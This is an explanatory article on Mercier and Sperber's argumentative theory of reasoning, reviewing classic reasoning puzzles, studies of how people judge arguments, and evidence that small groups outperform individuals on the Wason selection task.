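# The argumentative theory of reasoning and how well people reason in groups

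## What does the argumentative theory of reasoning claim?

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a hypothesis in cognitive science that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly so that speakers could find reasons to convince others and listeners could judge the reasons they heard. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out the standard version of the theory in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) and expanded it in a book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). If they are right, a person who thinks through a problem alone is using the ability outside the setting that suits it, and should do better when arguing with someone who disagrees.

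Most psychologists have held that people reason for their own benefit, to correct their first impressions and so reach truer beliefs and better decisions. In 2011 Mercier and Sperber traced this view back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks. In a 2025 encyclopedia entry, *Reasoning and Argumentation*, Mercier instead places Aristotle among writers who hardly separated reasoning from argument, and says the individualist view came later, with Descartes.

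The view that reasoning serves to improve a person's own beliefs doesn't fit how badly people reason. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that people fail simple problems in logic and probability. Thinking longer often doesn't help, because people spend the time finding support for the answer they already had. In an interview with The Monkey Cage, *Most of what you think you know about human reasoning is wrong* (2017), Mercier pointed out that a mechanism for improving beliefs should find reasons why one might be wrong, and that human reasoning mostly does the opposite. In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) also find it odd that only humans seem to reason, since an all-purpose tool for better thinking would be useful to almost any animal.

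### Three puzzles

Three short puzzles show this kind of failure. They require no special knowledge, and their solutions are easy to follow once somebody explains them.

The first is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are E, K, 4 and 7. Someone proposes the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

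The answer is E and 7, because only a card that pairs a vowel with an odd number can break the rule. The E might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K cannot break the rule because it is not a vowel. Most people correctly choose the E but then choose the 4, which cannot break the rule whether it has a vowel or a consonant on its back. (Someone might think the rule also requires every even number to have a vowel on its back, but then all four cards need turning, so E and 4 is still wrong.) According to Mercier and Sperber, only about 10 percent of people working alone solve the task.

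People seem to choose the 4 because the wording of the rule brings it to mind, and the choice seems to have little to do with a wish to confirm or refute anything. In a 1973 experiment, Evans and Lynch added a "not" to the rule, so that a vowel required a number that was not even. People still chose E and 4, which is the correct answer to the new version. On Mercier and Sperber's reading, people start reasoning only afterwards, when they look for a justification for the cards they have already picked.

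In the bat and ball puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, because if the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x is 0.05. Ten cents comes to mind at once because $1.10 splits neatly into a dollar and ten cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The mistake is to treat the dollar as the price of the bat instead of the difference between the two prices.

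In the third puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. The tempting mistake is to conclude that nobody can tell, because the puzzle doesn't say whether Linda is married, without trying both possibilities.

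### Reasoning and intuition

Mercier and Sperber use the word "reasoning" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. They use "inference" for any process that takes in information and produces a new conclusion. People make nearly all inferences without noticing, as when they judge how far away an object is or work out what a speaker means. In an intuitive inference, a person is aware of the conclusion but not of the grounds for it. For example, a diner might glance at a dish on the next table and feel sure that she would love it, without knowing why. She reasons only when she attends to a reason for the conclusion, such as that the dish comes with a sauce she liked last time.

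Mercier and Sperber hold that reasoning itself runs on a special kind of intuition, about whether one statement supports another. Their example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Nearly everyone who meets the argument finds it convincing immediately, yet philosophers still disagree about what makes it a good argument, if it is one. A longer proof is a chain of such steps, each of which somebody has to find convincing. The theory therefore only partly resembles the dual-process theories that have been popular in psychology for some decades, in which a fast, intuitive "System 1" makes mistakes and a slow, deliberate "System 2" corrects them. Mercier places reasoning inside System 1, as one specialised mechanism among many, quick and largely unconscious. It looks like a general-purpose faculty because reasons can be about anything.

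According to the argumentative theory, a person who answers "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle may have reasoning that is working properly. The answer feels right to them, and a large part of what reasoning is for is finding reasons for answers people already have. If reasoning were instead a separate system for checking intuitions, that person would be failing to use it or using a defective one.

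### From communication to argument

Mercier and Sperber use "function" as biologists do, to mean an effect of a trait that helps explain why the trait evolved and lasted. A trait may have several functions. Human feet serve for both running and walking, but they are better built for walking, which is good evidence that walking is their main function. Reasoning can likewise have more than one use, including sometimes helping a solitary thinker. Mercier and Sperber identify its main function by asking which use it fits best.

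The argument for the theory begins with communication. People rely on what others tell them far more than any other animal does, and they gain enormously from it. But as Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) observe in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a listener hopes for true and relevant information, while a speaker hopes to produce some effect on the listener, and the most effective message may be false. If lies and errors harmed listeners more than communication helped them, they would stop listening and speakers would have no reason to speak, so communication can last only if it benefits both sides on average.

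Sperber and colleagues propose that humans evolved a set of mental checks against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. Listeners need this protection because human speech, unlike some animal signals, mostly lacks a built-in guarantee of honesty. A peacock's tail, for example, is a reliable sign of strength because only a strong bird can carry one. Some of the checks concern whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and others concern whether the message fits what the listener already believes. Vigilance is compatible with a great deal of trust. People on a crowded pavement walk close to strangers without fear because everybody is monitoring everybody else a little, mostly without being aware of it. Three-year-olds already take some account of how competent an informant is, and the ability to distrust an ill-meaning one develops between about three and six.

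Vigilance also has drawbacks, however. If you believe that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, either Lucy is mistaken or Gil is not a doctor, since hardly anyone qualifies that young. A listener who always kept the old belief in such cases would be safe from liars but would learn very little. Honest speakers would lose out too, because the listener would reject their true messages.

Reasons are a way around this. Sperber and colleagues adapt an exchange from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which Andy remarks to Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. She mentions instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and if not, he will probably believe her because the claim is so plausible. He has to trust Barbara only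 about the visits, and can judge for himself how well a girlfriend in New York would explain them.

Barbara gets across a message that trust alone would not have carried, and Andy gains a belief, quite possibly a true one, that he would otherwise have rejected. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier argues that this mutual benefit explains why the practice could survive in evolution. On this account, reasoning consists of two matched skills. Speakers use it to overcome their listeners' vigilance, and listeners use it as a finer form of vigilance, changing their minds when the reasons are good enough but not otherwise.

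The theory's steps are consistent with one another, but explaining coherently what a trait is good for does not show that it evolved for that purpose. Sperber and colleagues describe several of their assumptions as rather speculative. Mercier and Sperber concede that archaeology can hardly reveal whether early humans argued, and they can only point to anthropologists who have seen people arguing in small-scale societies. They base their case on predictions about how people reason now, and it is still disputed whether such predictions can settle a question about evolution.

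### What the 2017 book adds

The 2011 paper is about persuasion. In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber give reasoning a second social function, justifying oneself. Humans cooperate with many non-relatives and have to choose their partners. Mercier and Sperber argue that this choice depends heavily on reputation, which forms through testimony and gossip, and that most conduct is open to more than one interpretation. Someone who arrives late for a shared job may be lazy or may have missed a bus. Such people benefit from explaining themselves, and everyone else benefits from considering whether the explanation is any good. Because the enlarged theory covers justification as well as argument, Mercier and Sperber prefer to call it "interactionist", although Mercier still treats "argumentative" and "interactionist" as interchangeable on his website.

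Several findings from the 2011 paper fit the wider theory better. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2008) let participants choose between a short, pleasant task and a long, hard one, knowing that a stranger would get the other. Those who took the easy task rated their conduct as fairer than people on the receiving end did. The difference disappeared when participants had to judge their conduct while doing a second mental task. They seem to have needed spare mental capacity to excuse themselves. Simonson (1989) offered people a choice between a cheaper beer and a better one, priced so that both sold about equally well. When he added a third beer that cost more than the better one but was no better, more people chose the better one. The third beer changed nothing about the first two, but it gave buyers a way to justify their choice.

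Adding a second function lets the theory accommodate more results, so any single result tests it less severely. The theory relies almost entirely on the argumentative function to explain experiments on group problem-solving.

### The predictions, and what would count against them

Mercier and Sperber know that evolutionary hypotheses have a reputation as "just so" stories, and they accept that their hypothesis would be false if the main features of reasoning fit some other function. Its predictions follow from the difference between giving reasons and receiving them.

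The theory predicts that people are biased when they produce reasons, because a speaker who wants to persuade gains nothing by listing the points against herself. This would explain the myside bias (many psychologists call it confirmation bias), the tendency to find reasons mainly for what one already believes. Psychologists usually treat this bias as a defect, and often attribute it to limited memory or attention. But people are rather good at finding faults in claims they dislike, which counts against that explanation. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) gave participants a selection task in which the rule ascribed a stereotype to a group. Group members who faced an unflattering rule, and so wanted it to be false, solved the task more than half the time, compared with less than 20 percent in every other condition. Koriat and colleagues (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions, such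 as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome, and then asked for reasons. Those who had to list reasons for their answer were as overconfident as those who listed none, presumably because people come up with supporting reasons unprompted. Those who had to list reasons against their answer were much less overconfident.

Mercier and Sperber are less clear than they should be about what would refute this prediction. In their 2011 paper, they say it would be refuted if people could easily set the bias aside or showed it only in argumentative settings. Yet a few pages earlier they predict that the genuine bias should occur only in argumentative situations. The two statements are compatible if much solitary thinking counts as rehearsal for an argument, as they go on to propose. But then almost any solitary bias can be explained as rehearsal, and the only clean test left is whether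 people can easily set the bias aside.

The theory also predicts that people are undemanding about the reasons they produce, or "lazy", as Mercier puts it. In his example, Sarah and Martin are choosing between apartments in Soho and Brooklyn. Martin argues for Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah replies that it would lengthen hers, and he answers that she travels to work only twice a week. Martin could have prepared for that objection, but Sarah might have raised any of a dozen others, and waiting to hear her objection takes less effort than preparing for them all. People's first arguments should therefore be rather poor and improve when challenged. It would count against the theory if people who were alone, with no critic in view, regularly tested their arguments against objections before offering them, or if their arguments stayed just as weak after someone objected.

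The same people should be demanding and fairly objective when they evaluate other people's reasons. A listener who fell for bad arguments would be easy to exploit, and one who rejected good arguments for being unwelcome would lose the benefit of listening. Evidence that weak arguments move listeners as much as strong ones, or that strong arguments fail whenever their conclusion is unwelcome, would count against the theory. Mercier and Sperber say the theory would be a "nonstarter" if people were unskilled at arguing. They also grant that skill alone proves little, since other theories allow for it. Evaluation is also hard to observe directly. Sarah may fully accept the point about Martin's commute and still prefer Soho because her other reasons outweigh it. An experimenter who recorded only her final choice might conclude that she had ignored him.

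The theory predicts that biased speakers and demanding listeners should reason better together than any of them would alone. Each person looks for arguments for one answer, which is less work than examining every answer from all sides, and the others reject the arguments that don't hold up. For this to work, the members have to disagree, or nobody will test the arguments, and they need some shared interest in getting the right answer. Mercier and Sperber add that the group should be small. When everyone agrees from the start, the theory implies a worse result, in which supporting arguments pile up without scrutiny and people may leave with a more extreme view than they brought.

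The prediction would fail if groups that met these conditions did no better than individuals on problems that at least one member could solve. It would also be in doubt if groups improved for reasons other than exchanging arguments, for example because everyone copied the most confident person. Groups do far better than individuals on the selection task, so researchers mainly disagree about why this happens and how far the result extends to other kinds of problem.

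### Problems with and without a provable answer

For that last question, researchers divide problems into two kinds. An intellective task, a term Mercier and Sperber take from the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis (1986), has an answer that someone can show to be correct within a system the group shares, such as logic or arithmetic. All three puzzles above are intellective. Someone who has seen that the ball costs five cents can prove it to the others by adding up the prices aloud. A judgmental task is a question of taste, value or estimation, where no member can demonstrate an answer to the rest. Examples include choosing which apartment to rent and guessing the number of sweets in a jar. The jar contains a definite number, but nobody in the group can prove what it is.

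The words about a shared system are important. Mercier gives the case of someone who knows that if there is a lion there will be lion tracks, sees lion tracks, and concludes that there is a lion. The inference is invalid in classical logic, since something else might have made the tracks, but it is an excellent guide to action in lion country. A group that had not agreed to judge by logic could reasonably split over it, and the logician could not prove the point in a way the others were bound to accept. Many problems also fall between the two poles. Medical diagnoses, economic forecasts and verdicts on whether somebody is lying have right answers, and evidence can strongly favour one of them, but a doctor with the right diagnosis usually cannot prove it to her colleagues on the spot the way she could prove the price of the ball.

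## Are people better at judging arguments than at making them?

The argumentative theory depends on people being poor at producing arguments and good at judging other people's. If listeners were as careless as speakers, people in a discussion would only spread bad arguments. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people produce weak arguments but less evidence that they judge arguments well, and some findings seem to contradict the second claim.

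### Weak arguments for one side

When people defend an opinion, they tend to stop at the first argument that sounds right. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) cites two older studies. Perkins (1985) found that many participants could justify their views only with arguments that made "superficial sense", and Kuhn (1991) found that people failed to offer genuine evidence.

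People search for outside support in the same one-sided way. In an experiment by Windschitl and colleagues (2013), which Mercier describes, participants guessed which of two paintings other people would prefer. They then chose which reviews of the paintings to read, seeing only the reviews' titles, and tended to pick ones that seemed likely to favour the painting they had named.

But bias alone would not stop anyone from solving the bat-and-ball puzzle. According to *Natural born arguers*, a paper that applies the theory to teaching, someone who looked only for arguments in favour of ten cents would still discover the mistake if she checked her argument. Most people don't check, and only about 15 percent get the right answer. So the theory has to explain people's low standards for their own arguments as well as their bias.

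The studies collected in *Natural born arguers* support the prediction that people can't easily set aside the myside bias. Intelligent, educated and open-minded people have the bias too, and paying participants for correct answers makes no difference. People who learn about biases readily spot them in others but still miss their own. Long practice in arguing with other people does seem to help a little. Mercier reports that students who have argued extensively later write more balanced essays and anticipate more counterarguments, even when working alone.

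### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

Comparing how people make arguments in one study with how they judge them in another proves little, because the arguments differ. Trouche and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge their own arguments from a few minutes earlier without realizing the arguments were theirs. They used a method called choice blindness, in which an experimenter leads people to believe they gave an answer that they did not give. In an earlier study, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed some of participants' answers to a questionnaire about morals. Many participants missed the switch and argued in detail for the opposite of their original answers.

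In the first experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 237 people living in the United States solved five short logic problems online. Each was a syllogism, an argument from premises to a conclusion, with one premise left unstated. Participants chose among five possible answers and explained their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer, supposedly from another participant, with an argument for it. They could then change their minds. On one of the five problems, the researchers swapped the two answers, so that participants saw their own answer presented as someone else's and the other answer presented as theirs.

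If a participant had got that problem wrong, the screen showed the valid answer as hers and her real answer, in her own words, as somebody else's. If she had got it right, the screen showed the most common wrong answer as hers and her own valid argument as somebody else's. In both cases, a participant who stuck with the answer shown as hers was rejecting her own argument.

Afterwards the researchers described the trick and asked whether people had noticed it. Although 53 percent said they had, only about a third of these could say which problem had been altered, so fewer people probably noticed than said they did. The other 47 percent had apparently taken their own argument for someone else's, and 56 percent of them rejected it. Those who had argued for an invalid answer rejected their argument 66 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those who had argued for the valid answer.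 Across both groups, the share with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 percent.

To check whether people had improved simply because they saw the problem a second time, the researchers ran a second experiment with 174 participants. This time, people first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw the problem again, wrote an argument for their answer, and could change it. Writing the argument had almost no effect, as 141 participants kept their quick answer and 23 changed it. They abandoned 13 percent of valid answers and 17 percent of invalid ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (The paper's discussion gives 5 percent for the invalid answers, which does not match its results.) The average score over the five problems stayed at 2.9.

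After the swap, 46 percent of participants said they had noticed it. Those who did not report noticing rejected their own argument 58 percent of the time. Among them, 69 percent rejected an argument for an invalid answer, and 43 percent rejected one for the valid answer. The same people had shown no ability to tell their good answers from their bad ones while defending them.

This is the most direct evidence for the asymmetry, but it has limits. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a write-up in the magazine Discover, suggests that the people who missed the swap may not have been paying much attention. They also tended to be weaker solvers. In the first experiment, 64 percent of those who had answered correctly reported noticing the swap, compared with 41 percent of those who had answered wrongly. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because inattentive people should reject good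 and bad arguments at about the same rate. But nobody knows how the stronger solvers would have judged their own arguments. The swap also narrowed five possible answers to two, so some participants may have recognised the valid answer without finding fault in the argument against it.

The participants rejected more than 40 percent of the valid arguments and accepted about a third of the invalid ones. They were clearly better at judging arguments than at making them, but still far less reliable than the "objective and demanding" listener Mercier describes.

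Trouche and colleagues think people are careless about any argument whose conclusion they already accept. This always includes their own arguments, but authorship itself doesn't make the difference. For example, many people judge the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" to be valid because they believe the conclusion. It is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that cows, which also need water, are flowers. A listener who already agrees with the speaker may therefore be no better than the speaker at catching a bad argument.

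### Strong arguments and weak ones

More direct evidence comes from the studies of persuasion that Mercier reviews, in which good arguments persuade people more than bad ones on issues they care about. People also discount an appeal to authority when the authority is not an expert or has a conflict of interest. Many of these studies rely on common sense to decide which arguments are strong, and researchers have looked for a more exact standard.

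One such standard comes from Bayesian probability, which describes how evidence should change a belief. It measures an argument's strength by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In the earlier example, Barbara wants to persuade Andy that their friend Steve has a girlfriend and mentions that he often visits New York. Suppose such visits are three times as likely if he has a girlfriend there as if he has none. The argument then has a strength of three, and Andy should multiply his odds by three. If he started at one to four, or 20 percent, he should move to three to four, or about 43 percent. Another friend who started at even odds should move to three to one, or 75 percent. The two can agree on the argument's strength and still disagree about Steve. If Steve's job took him to New York just as often either way, the ratio would be one and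 the visits should not change anyone's odds.

Researchers using this measure, including Hahn and Oaksford (2007), find that people respond sensibly to changes in the strength of everyday arguments and reject many fallacies.

Adults might have learned all this at school or from years of argument, so the theory's defenders have also looked at children. Mercier (2011), in *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children*, argues that children have basic argument skills from early on, and that they favour their own side as soon as they begin to argue. In one experiment he describes, three-year-olds heard two characters disagree about where a dog had gone. One said he had seen it go in the direction he indicated. The other gave a circular argument, that the dog went this way because it went in this direction. The children tended to believe the one who said he had seen the dog. Young children also adapt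 their own arguments. Preschoolers playing together are more likely to give a reason for an unconventional move than for an ordinary one, and more likely to spell out a premise when they have grounds to think the listener doesn't know it.

These skills vary by task. In another experiment, children up to the age of eight had trouble telling strong arguments from poor ones when the arguments were about whether to divide something unequally. Spotting an empty reason about a dog is much easier than weighing reasons about fairness, and a child who can do the first may not be able to do the second.

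For the theory to work, good arguments must also tend to lead to true conclusions. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues tested this in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (2023). Teams of 5 to 21 people wrote 279 explanations of their answers to problems in logic, reading, probability, estimation and several other areas. The researchers then showed pairs of explanations for the same problem to 218 untrained raters, who picked the one that justified its answer better. When one answer was more accurate, the raters chose its explanation 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Six experts with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning did so 74 percent of the time.

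Success varied widely from problem to problem. Untrained raters chose the more accurate side 98 percent of the time on a visual pattern puzzle and 51 percent of the time on an estimate of the number of sweets in a jar, where nobody can prove the answer. Even when a problem has a provable answer, people may fail to recognise the better explanation. On a probability problem of this kind, where only 7 percent of the answers were correct, the untrained raters did little better than chance and the experts scored 44 percent. On one problem about criticising an argument, the untrained raters chose the less accurate side almost two times in three.

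The raters in the study by Marcoci and colleagues had read the problems themselves, so some may have worked out the answer first and then favoured whichever explanation agreed with it. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that correct answers tend to come with explanations people like than it does that people judge explanations on their merits.

### Unwelcome evidence

Psychologists have long suspected that people judge arguments unfairly when they dislike the conclusion. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) and Taber and Lodge (2006) found that people scrutinise unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, a pattern known as biased assimilation. *Natural born arguers* discusses a related study by Edwards and Smith (1996), in which opponents of the death penalty rated an argument for keeping it as weaker than supporters did. The argument was that a death sentence ensures that a person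 will never commit another crime.

The theory predicts that people look hardest at arguments they disagree with, and in the swap experiment, people who disagreed with their own argument became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. It would count against the theory, however, if people rated an argument lower merely because they disliked its conclusion. In Bayesian terms, supporters and opponents of the death penalty may start from different odds, but they should roughly agree on the factor by which an argument multiplies those odds.

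*Natural born arguers* replies that such ratings combine two steps. An opponent of the death penalty reads an argument for it and may well see that it has some force. It doesn't change her mind, so she looks for counterarguments, as she would in a conversation, and easily finds some. She might think that life imprisonment would also protect the public. Her rating on the questionnaire then reflects both her first impression and these counterarguments. On this account, she judged the argument fairly at first, and the bias entered when she began to produce her own arguments.

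If this is right, the bias should shrink when an argument leaves no room for a reply, and Mercier reports that it does. On problems like the bat and ball, people who are very confident in the wrong answer are as likely to change their minds as people who are unsure of it, once they see the argument for the correct one. But few people care what the ball costs, so this is weak evidence that people judge arguments fairly on subjects many care about, such as the death penalty.

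Mercier also says that messages in favour of the flu vaccine have had little effect, while discussions with experts have increased support for vaccination. This fits the idea that people reject the messages because nobody answers their objections. But the discussions may have worked for other reasons, such as people trusting an expert in person more than a leaflet.

The reply therefore explains how fair listeners could give biased ratings, but it doesn't establish that they do. In his 2016 review, Mercier himself listed as an open question whether prior beliefs bias people's evaluation of an argument at the moment they hear it. According to *Natural born arguers*, the most persuasive evidence of fair evaluation is indirect and comes from the success of group discussion. This reasoning is a little circular, because the theory also uses fair evaluation to explain why groups succeed. To avoid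 the circularity, researchers would have to measure people's first reactions to arguments on subjects they care about, before they have had time to think of objections.

The distinction between judging arguments and making them matters less for someone reading a newspaper alone. Nobody answers her objections, and Mercier accepts that she may end up more confident in her original view.

### Right answers that come at once

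Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, found that many people begin with the right answer. This challenges the usual picture of the lone reasoner, who begins with a wrong intuition and then finds bad reasons for it.

In one problem used by Bago and De Neys, a group consists of 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, and all you know about a person picked at random is that he is strong. The word "strong" suggests a boxer, but a technician is more likely because technicians far outnumber boxers. According to the standard dual-process account, people think of the boxer first and reach the technician only if they stop to correct themselves. Bago and De Neys asked people for an immediate answer, then let them think for as long as they liked and answer again. Their four experiments used both this type of problem and syllogisms like the one about roses.

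The researchers tried to keep people from thinking before their first answer. One experiment gave people three seconds, about the time it takes to read the problem and click on an answer. Another made them remember a pattern of dots while they answered, and a further experiment used both the dots and the deadline. None of these constraints made correct first answers less common.

People ended up with the right answer on about 40 percent of the problems like the boxer one and 48 percent of the syllogisms. They had given that answer immediately in 75 percent of the correct boxer-type trials and 88 percent of the correct syllogism trials. They switched from wrong to right on only 10 percent of all boxer-type trials and 6 percent of all syllogism trials. Each problem offered only two answers, so some of the immediate correct answers must have been lucky guesses. But people gave these answers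 with high confidence, which is unlikely if they were guessing. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reached the same conclusion about the bat-and-ball puzzle after seven further studies.

The results partly support the argumentative theory, because they confirm that people seldom correct themselves by thinking alone. People corrected about 15 percent of their wrong first answers on the boxer type and 11 percent on the syllogisms, but they also abandoned about 10 and 8 percent of their right ones. They were only slightly more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one, much as Trouche and colleagues found when people wrote out their justifications.

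The quick right answers are harder to interpret, because they might come from very fast reasoning or from an intuition that involves no reasons at all, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two. Their speed is consistent with the theory, since Mercier and Sperber regard reasoning itself as quick and intuitive. But the results give the theory only weak support, and they are stronger evidence against the competing dual-process account.

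*The smart intuitor* reports that people with greater cognitive capacity stand out on reasoning problems mainly for having correct intuitions. Capacity had a correlation of 0.44 with giving the right answer at once, and of 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. But someone who is right immediately may not be able to say why. In a conference poster, Beauvais (2024) reported that in two of three tasks, people more often gave sound justifications for their correct answers when they had had time to think than when they had answered under time pressure. A group may therefore include a member who has the right answer from the start but no good argument for it.

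## How much better do groups do than individuals?

David Moshman and Molly Geil's *Collaborative reasoning* (1998) is a much-cited comparison of groups and individuals on the selection task. They gave the puzzle to 143 undergraduates. Thirty-two worked alone, and only 9 percent of them chose the right two cards. The other 111 worked in 20 groups of five or six. Ten groups discussed the puzzle from the start, and 70 percent of them solved it. In the other ten, members answered on their own before the discussion, and 80 percent of these groups solved it. Both kinds of group beat the individuals by far too much for luck to explain, though the difference between 70 and 80 percent is a single group and means very little.

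Groups do better partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle alone. But if about one person in eleven can do that, only about four in ten groups of this size would include such a person, so some of the successful groups probably had no one who could.

Fifty-seven students answered both before and after their discussion. Thirty-five changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and two changed from the right answer to a wrong one. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups had worked out the solution together, and that imitation and peer pressure did not explain their success. The direction of the changes supports this, because most people start with a wrong answer, so members who gave in to the majority would usually have stayed wrong or become wrong. However, the 37 changes came from only ten groups and are not independent, since members of the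 same group influence one another. Some members may also have followed a confident person who happened to be right.

### Later results on the selection task

Later studies have also found that groups do better, but by smaller margins. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) gives figures for two of them. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found that 9 percent of answers were correct among individuals and 50 percent in groups. Their results suggest that people also improve when group members compete. In a study by Mercier and other colleagues, the figures were 20 and 63 percent. Most of this research used participants from rich Western countries, but Japanese groups also outperformed individuals on a puzzle like the one about Paul, Linda and Patrick.

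*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2023) is the largest collection of group discussions of the selection task, and it includes full transcripts. It contains 500 conversations, usually among about three people. Eighteen come from a pilot study with volunteers from a university psychology department. For the other 482, the researchers hired people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants first chose their cards alone. They then discussed the puzzle in a text chat, which the researchers asked them to keep up for five to seven minutes, and chose again. They did not have to agree on an answer. Mechanical Turk participants each received two dollars, plus another dollar for a correct answer.

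| Study | Correct alone | Correct with discussion | What the second figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil | 9% | 70% and 80% | Groups, in two conditions |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% | Answers in the group condition |
| Mercier and other colleagues | 20% | 63% | Answers in the group condition |
| Karadzhov and colleagues, pilot | 19% | 57% | Members' own final answers |
| Karadzhov and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | 11% | 32% | Members' own final answers |

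The share of correct answers tripled on Mechanical Turk, but two-thirds of the participants still got the puzzle wrong after discussing it. Karadzhov and colleagues also report that 64 percent of the groups improved, meaning that their average score rose. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier results, because the scores include partial credit. A participant earns a quarter of a point for each card she correctly turns over or leaves alone. Someone who chooses E and 4 scores 0.5, because she is right to turn over the E and to leave the K. If she adds the 7 after the discussion, her score rises to 0.75, although her answer is still wrong.

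### Finding an answer that nobody had

Karadzhov and colleagues report that in 43.8 percent of the groups with a correct final answer, no member was correct at the start. A group counts as having a correct final answer if at least one member was right after the discussion, whether or not the others agreed. Some of these members may have found the right pair just by trying different combinations. Even so, the figure suggests that discussion often does more than pass on an answer somebody already has.

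In one three-person conversation in DeliData, a participant asks the others for their answers, and the first replies give a common wrong solution. Somebody then suggests considering a different one, and the group eventually settles on the vowel and the odd number.

This can happen without any member seeing the whole solution at once. Suppose Ann has chosen the E and the 4, while Ben wants to turn over all four cards. Ben can explain that he wants the 7 because a vowel on its back would break the rule, which Ann had missed. Ann can ask what he expects to learn from the K, and he will have no good reply. If they then ask the same question about the 4, they are left with the E and the 7. Each has corrected a mistake that the other was unlikely to notice alone.

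The transcripts are consistent with this. In conversations that reached the right answer without a correct member at the start, 44 percent of messages gave or asked for reasons, compared with 38 percent in conversations that started with a correct member. Fewer messages only proposed a set of cards (30 percent, compared with 36 percent). These differences are modest and do not prove that the extra reasoning produced the right answers, since a group that already has a correct member may need less reasoning.

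Correct members were less persuasive than Moshman and Geil's results might suggest. When exactly one member started with the right answer, that person persuaded at least one other member in only 35 percent of conversations. But the group persuaded a correct member to change to a wrong answer in only 4 percent of all conversations.

### Why the online groups gained less

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) rescored 100 of the DeliData groups to compare them with language models. When only exact answers counted, 41 percent of the groups improved and 4 percent got worse. The share that improved rose to 77 percent when partly correct selections also received credit. Both counts used the same answers, so whether most groups improved depends on the scoring method.

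Shao also checked how often all the members of a group ended with the same answer. When he counted every member, only 24 percent of groups did, with 11 percent agreeing on the right cards and 13 percent on wrong ones. But about a fifth of participants never posted a message, and DeliData records the last cards each person selected, so a silent member can keep an old answer while everyone else agrees on a new one. When Shao counted only people who had posted, 57 percent of groups agreed. The figure was 52 percent when he used only the answers people had submitted, and 51 percent among the 45 groups in which everyone had posted.

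He gives the split between right and wrong answers only for the lowest of these figures. If the same split held for the others, about a quarter of the groups would have agreed on the right cards, still far below the 70 and 80 percent that Moshman and Geil found.

The gap also remains when individual members are counted instead of groups. At least 35 of Moshman and Geil's 57 students, or 61 percent, ended with the right answer, compared with about a third of the participants in DeliData. Scoring and silent members therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

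Typing may make arguments harder to follow than speech, and people can ignore a question more easily in a chat than when sitting at the same table. Lack of time may also be a reason, since participants had only a few minutes to find out what the others had chosen, type their arguments and answer objections. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024), a further analysis of the same conversations, found that longer discussions went with larger gains, but the correlation was only 0.10. A long discussion may be a sign that a group is struggling, so we can infer little from this about what would happen if every group had more time.

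Requiring a single answer could also matter. Members who have to agree must deal with an objection or give up their own position, whereas participants in DeliData could leave a disagreement unresolved. In the original study, Karadzhov and colleagues labelled only 111 of about 14,000 messages as disagreement and more than 2,000 as agreement. The real number of disagreements is higher, because they labelled a disagreement that came with a reason as reasoning. Groups whose members agreed more at the end also tended to improve more (correlation 0.36). This does not show that requiring agreement would help, because a good argument can produce both agreement and a better score.

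The pilot study is the most useful comparison, because its participants used the same chat and the same puzzle. They went from 19 to 57 percent correct, a gain of 38 percentage points, compared with 21 on Mechanical Turk. They also wrote more, 39 messages per conversation instead of 28. Karadzhov and colleagues suggest that the volunteers were more dedicated. The estimate is rough because there were only 18 groups, and the volunteers were better at the puzzle to begin with. Still, the pilot shows that people can improve a lot in a text chat without having to agree.

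The groups in DeliData were also smaller than Moshman and Geil's. Karadzhov and colleagues found that groups of three or more gained more than pairs, mainly because they began with a wider range of answers. Once they took that range into account, group size did not help predict how much a group would gain. This fits the argumentative theory, which predicts that people test each other's arguments when they disagree.

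None of these studies varied the medium, the time limit or the demand for agreement while keeping everything else the same. The recounts show that scoring and silent members affect the results, but the other explanations are still plausible guesses.

### Is the accepted answer right?

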